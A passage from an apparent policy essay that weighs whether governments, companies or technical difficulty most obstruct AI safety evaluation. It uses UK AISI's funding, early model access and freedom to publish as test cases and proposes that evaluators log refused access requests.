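| Reversals | After newer models have replaced those in dispute | Soon enough for researchers to test the same models |
| UK AISI | Fewer reports, and none that embarrass ministers | Findings against British ministries or companies |

Researchers who face little obstruction would provide the best test of whether states are the decisive threat. If UK AISI still has money, early access and freedom to publish in 2028, but its directors still have no evidence that safety methods work on the most capable models, technical difficulty will explain the failure better than interference does. Interference would be the better explanation if a method succeeded in open trials but a government barred its inventors from sharing it with developers abroad. If companies are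 the main threat, evaluators should keep losing access without any official asking for it.

Some outcomes would be consistent with every view. If nothing terrible has happened by 2028, safety methods may have worked, or the models may still have been too weak to test them. If an institute goes quiet, its staff may have left for better pay, its access may have ended, or a minister may have told it to stop. Evaluators could make such cases easier to judge by recording now which models they ask to test, who refuses, and the reasons given.
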